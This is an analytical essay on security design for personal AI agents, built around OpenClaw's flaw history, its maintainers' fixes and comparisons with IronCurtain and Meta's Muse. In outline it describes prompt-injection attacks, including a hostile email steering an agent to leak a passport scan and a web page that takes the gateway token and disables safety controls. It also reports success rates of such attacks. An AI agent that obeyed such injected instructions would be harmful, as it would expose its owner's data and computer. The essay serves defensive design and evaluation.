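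The result also depends on the owner's errands. Someone who mostly needs errands done on websites would lose much more with drafts, and someone whose clients send instructions by email would lose more with separate agents. A cautious owner could start with drafts and add a separate agent for each recurring errand, such as flight check-in for a frequent traveller. Full access without approvals is reasonable only for accounts that the owner could accept losing.

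## Building security in from the start or adding it later

Designers can choose any of these three set-ups before they write any code. Once people are using an agent, its developers have less freedom, because splitting it into separate agents would break skills and connections that users rely on. OpenClaw's maintainers were in that position by February 2026, and the project's history is the best available test of how much security can be added to an existing agent.

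### The case for building it in

Provos wrote IronCurtain after watching OpenClaw spread. In *IronCurtain*, he argues that developers who "bolt on" security after the features will end up with powerful agents on "brittle foundations". A policy needs a single place that every action passes through, and Provos designed the rest of IronCurtain around that place. In an agent built without one, actions reach the outside world by many routes, and whoever adds the controls later has to find them all.

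The principles behind this argument are much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing protection. Four of them bear directly on the dispute:

- **Complete mediation:** the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- **Economy of mechanism:** the design is small enough for people to inspect line by line, because ordinary use rarely reveals a hole in the protection.
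- **Fail-safe defaults:** a program has no access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks something, which people notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed.
- **Psychological acceptability:** the protection is easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

The other four principles are least privilege, a design that doesn't depend on secrecy, requiring two keys where feasible, and sharing as little machinery as possible between users. Complete mediation is especially hard to add later because it requires a view of the whole system. Added checks also make a program bigger, which conflicts with economy of mechanism.

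### The case for adding it later

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They observed that even systems built with security as an important goal had flaws that let people bypass the controls. Nobody had a complete method for building a large general-purpose system without such flaws. A product built with security in mind from the start will therefore still go through a period in which outsiders find its mistakes.

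Designers without users also have to guess what people will do. A post on OpenClaw's blog describes approval requests arriving faster than anyone can read them, until users switch to a mode that approves everything. IronCurtain's first release avoided many risks by doing less, since it couldn't read email. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, argues that a sandbox is enough for safe experiments but not for useful agents, which need real data and real permissions. That access leaves some risk, so makers have to watch what agents do and respond.

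Chrome is the usual precedent for adding a major protection to a finished product. When it was released in 2008, Chrome rendered web pages in sandboxed processes, but pages from different sites could share a process. An attacker who took over a shared process might read data from a bank's page in another tab. Site isolation gives each site its own process. Google turned it on for nearly all desktop users in 2018, after researchers disclosed Spectre, a processor flaw that made shared processes much more dangerous. The change increased Chrome's memory use by roughly 10%.

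The precedent is encouraging, but Chrome had two advantages. It already ran pages in separate sandboxed processes, and browsers had long followed the same-origin policy, which kept one site's scripts from reading another site's data. Google's engineers enforced that policy with a stronger boundary. A personal agent has to combine data from the user's inbox, files and airline, so engineers have no equally simple rule for where to put the boundaries.

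### OpenClaw's first months

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as an experiment and released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. A report published by IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes OpenClaw's security controls at launch as limited.

OpenClaw's gateway, which accepts connections and passes messages between the other components, also drew criticism. Techzine reports that it listened by default on every network interface, including any connected to the public internet. OpenClaw's current *Security* documentation page says that ordinary installations accept connections only from the same computer, while container images are exposed by default. The two accounts may describe different versions.

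The widely repeated count of exposed agents comes from SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. The company's researchers found more than 40,000 in their first 24 hours of scanning and flagged 35.4% as vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact count as 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses, but puts the vulnerable share at 63%. The percentages may differ because they cover different flaws or were taken at different times while the count was still rising.

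Later counts are higher. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* gives over 135,000 exposed instances, and *ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000, of which more than 15,000 were directly exploitable. SecurityScorecard's earlier figure, 35.4% of 40,000, comes to about 14,000, so the number of agents that attackers could take over may have changed little while the total grew. But the scans used different methods, and not every exposed agent is vulnerable.

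An attacker who takes over an exposed agent can use its access directly, without planting instructions in an email. In the flight errand, the attacker could read the inbox and open the passport scan.

Keeping the gateway off the internet wasn't always enough to protect it. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page obtain the gateway's access token, turn off the agent's safety controls and run commands on the owner's computer. Local-only installations were also vulnerable because the owner's browser made the connection. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in late January, before public disclosure on 3 February, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation. But the fix protects only owners who install it, and Techzine reports that most of the exposed agents were running older versions.

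### What hundreds of flaws had in common

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 advisories, which are notices of security flaws, from 31 January to 15 April. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway, 119 the connections to messaging services, 77 the code that decides which commands may run, and only 11 the text that the model reads.

That last figure may understate how common prompt injection was. According to OpenClaw's documentation, maintainers usually close a prompt injection report unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy, a sandbox or another documented boundary. An agent that emails a passport scan because a stranger asked for it may therefore never appear in the count.

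Many of the flaws came from a few design choices. Each of 15 messaging connections had its own code for checking a message's sender, and several relied on details the sender could change. The command rules checked a command's text, although the same command can be written in many ways. Suwansathit and colleagues also found three flaws, none rated critical, that together gave an attacker control of the host computer. They conclude that repairing one layer at a time won't reliably stop attacks that involve several layers, because each layer decided separately what to trust. This is strong evidence for Provos's side.

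*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 advisories by 15 May, more than the other study, so the two counts can be used to follow the rate over time. The last row below is the difference between the two totals.

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
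| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 4.4 |

The rate fell by about two-thirds from its peak, but only to where it had started. It also depends on how hard people look for flaws. The security company AISLE used an autonomous AI system to find 15 of the first 73.

Steinberger argues on OpenClaw's blog that the attention made the project look worse than it was. Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 security reports, and its maintainers closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. He also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents, because the researchers had disabled the guardrails and given the agents broad access. He believes openness made OpenClaw safer so quickly.

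### What the maintainers added

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenClaw moved to a foundation with OpenAI's financial and technical support. During 2026 its maintainers made several changes:

- A shared code library keeps a plugin's file operations inside its own folder. A plugin that may run arbitrary commands can still get around it.
- A routing component sends ordinary network traffic through a proxy that the owner configures. Some kinds of connection, and programs that OpenClaw didn't write, can bypass it.
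- The approval code examines commands hidden inside other commands and highlights them for the owner.
- OpenClaw refuses to install a release that its marketplace has marked as malicious and quarantined.
- A set of 148 rules searches proposed code for patterns that caused earlier flaws.

The maintainers had also planned to move the agent's stored sessions from loose files into a database, which removes many ways to mishandle files. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenClaw 2.0 made that change in August. Some of the year's fixes took features away from ordinary owners, and Steinberger acknowledges that most of the hardening addressed threats those owners would never face.

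One permissive default was deliberate. The documentation that excludes reports that show only prompt injection also states that, in a set-up with one trusted owner, the agent may run commands on the host computer without approval unless the owner tightens the settings. This is convenient for the owner but is the opposite of a fail-safe default, because if the hostile email in the flight errand led the model to issue a command, that command could run without anyone's approval.

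In September, the security firm Trail of Bits finished an audit of OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high severity and none critical, and that the maintainers had fixed every one that needed action. Suwansathit and colleagues had counted seven critical flaws in the gateway alone, but their count came from two and a half months of public reports, so it isn't directly comparable with the audit's.

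The flaws arose because permissions got lost as requests passed through several steps, and because the code sometimes checked one thing and then acted on another. These problems resemble the scattered decisions about trust that Suwansathit and colleagues described in April. The maintainers seem to have repaired individual flaws faster than the structure that produced them.

OpenClaw gained automatic checks against repeated mistakes and a block on releases known to be malicious, and its latest audit found no critical flaws. None of this establishes how often a hostile email succeeds. The closest evidence is from tests by Wang and colleagues, where 63.8% of attacks using malicious skills succeeded even with the best added defence. Those tests came before most of the year's changes, and nobody can tell from the advisories whether fewer attacks would succeed now.

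### Wrappers and rewrites

Other developers have built on OpenClaw or started from scratch. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw inside the OpenShell sandbox with safer default settings. NanoClaw is a much smaller agent that runs in containers and has little enough code for one person to read. IronClaw is a rewrite in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. It runs tools in separate sandboxes and keeps credentials out of them.

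NemoClaw leaves OpenClaw's internal structure unchanged and uses external controls to limit the damage it can do. The rewrites of OpenClaw can follow economy of mechanism (keeping the design simple) and complete mediation (checking every access) from the start, but they lack some of OpenClaw's features and have not had the scrutiny that produced its hundreds of advisories.

A new version of an agent isn't automatically safer. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 attacks on a variant called QClaw, and 113 succeeded. The success rate was 85.7% for attacks on credentials and 80% for attempts to move data out. Engineers can address both weaknesses by adding a credential store and a supervised exit for outgoing data around an existing agent.

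### Meta's five-month delay

Meta delayed Muse from April to September 2026 to work on its security, and one of its executives spoke of reaching a "minimum bar" before launch. OpenClaw's first owners took on the risk while its maintainers learned from the flaws. Meta bore more of the burden itself, because the delay left the market to its rivals for five months.

The delay made Muse more secure. It launched with a VM for each owner, hidden credentials and a supervised exit, whereas OpenClaw could run commands directly on its owner's computer. But researchers still found flaws in the software around the VM, and Meta postponed the Confidential VM until after launch.

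Comparing the two products by their number of known flaws would be unfair, because outsiders can read all of OpenClaw's code but not Muse's. Meta also had far more money and staff than one developer in Vienna. The delay supports building containment before launch, but it doesn't show that five more months would have removed the remaining flaws. A "minimum bar" also means little to an owner unless Meta explains what Muse had to pass.

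### What can wait and what can't

How well a protection can be added later depends on how much has to change:

| Protection | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Sandbox, supervised exit, credential store | The environment around the agent |
| Rules for tool calls | The tools, if their arguments don't show what they will do |
| Plan separation, data labels | The agent loop, the tools and the memory |
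| Separate identities for agents | The email, banking and other services |

Sandboxes, network exits and credential stores are the easiest to add later, provided they sit outside the program they restrict. OpenClaw's routing component runs inside the agent's own process, so some connections bypass it. NVIDIA advises starting the harness inside the sandbox, because a control is ineffective if the agent can act without going through it.

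Rules for tool calls depend on which tools the first designers chose. A rule can check the recipient field of an email tool, but a command line accepts almost any text, and the 77 flaws in OpenClaw's command checks show how hard it is to work out what that text will do. OpenClaw's maintainers could replace the command line with narrower tools, but many owners chose OpenClaw because it can run anything.

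Plan separation and data labels require deeper changes to the agent. CaMeL replaces the agent loop with a program, and FIDES needs a label on everything a tool returns. ZoneClaw adapts OpenClaw in this way, but only by restructuring it. An agent that has run for a year without labels has a year of memories with no record of their source. Its owner would have to discard them, review them or treat them all as untrusted.

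Giving an agent its own identity requires other companies' help. When the flight assistant logs in as its owner, the mail provider can't tell which of them sent a message. If the assistant had its own account, the provider could give it fewer permissions, record its actions separately and cut it off without locking out the owner.

Companies can already do much of this. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* recommends dedicated accounts with narrow, temporary permissions, separate from the sessions people use. OpenClaw's documentation gives similar advice for an agent that a company's staff share, and warns against signing it in to personal Apple or Google accounts.

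A private owner can partly limit access by giving the agent a separate mailbox and forwarding only the airline's confirmation. The agent then can't read the hostile email in the owner's inbox. But the airline would still have to offer a login that can check the owner in without changing the booking, and a bank would have to offer one that can pay only a single bill. Neither the owner nor the agent's maker can add these logins.

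Provos's side is therefore right that the structure should be built in from the start, though many individual controls can be added later, as the other side argues. A developer should decide early to use narrow tools, route every action through a single path and record where each piece of text came from. The exact rules can wait until people's habits are known. A sandbox can technically wait too, but it is easy to include and the first owners are exposed without it.

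### Judging a claim of "secure by design"

Provos mistrusts anyone who uses the word "secure" without qualification, and NVIDIA advises makers to state which paths a claim covers, what it assumes and what it leaves out. An owner or reviewer can ask four questions:

1. **What is guaranteed?** "The agent can't email anyone outside the address book" is a claim that someone can test. "Your data is safe" isn't. The answer should cover false or altered data as well as leaks, and state whether the protection is on by default.
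2. **Under which assumptions?** The email rule, for example, assumes that the agent can't edit the address book. Some claims also assume that the owner reads every approval request.
3. **What enforces it?** Code outside the agent's reach can support a guarantee. A model's training or a sentence in its instructions can't.
4. **Who tested it, and how?** An outside tester who adapts the attacks to the defence provides much better evidence than a maker running a fixed list. The result should name the version tested and what the tester was not allowed to attack.

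Meta's claim that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval is specific, so it does well on the first question. It assumes that the Sentinel is Muse's only route to the internet and that the owner's permissions are sensible. Meta hasn't made clear how much of the decision is made by code and how much by a model. Meta invites outsiders to attack Muse through a public bug bounty, but an unclaimed reward wouldn't prove that the Sentinel can't be bypassed.
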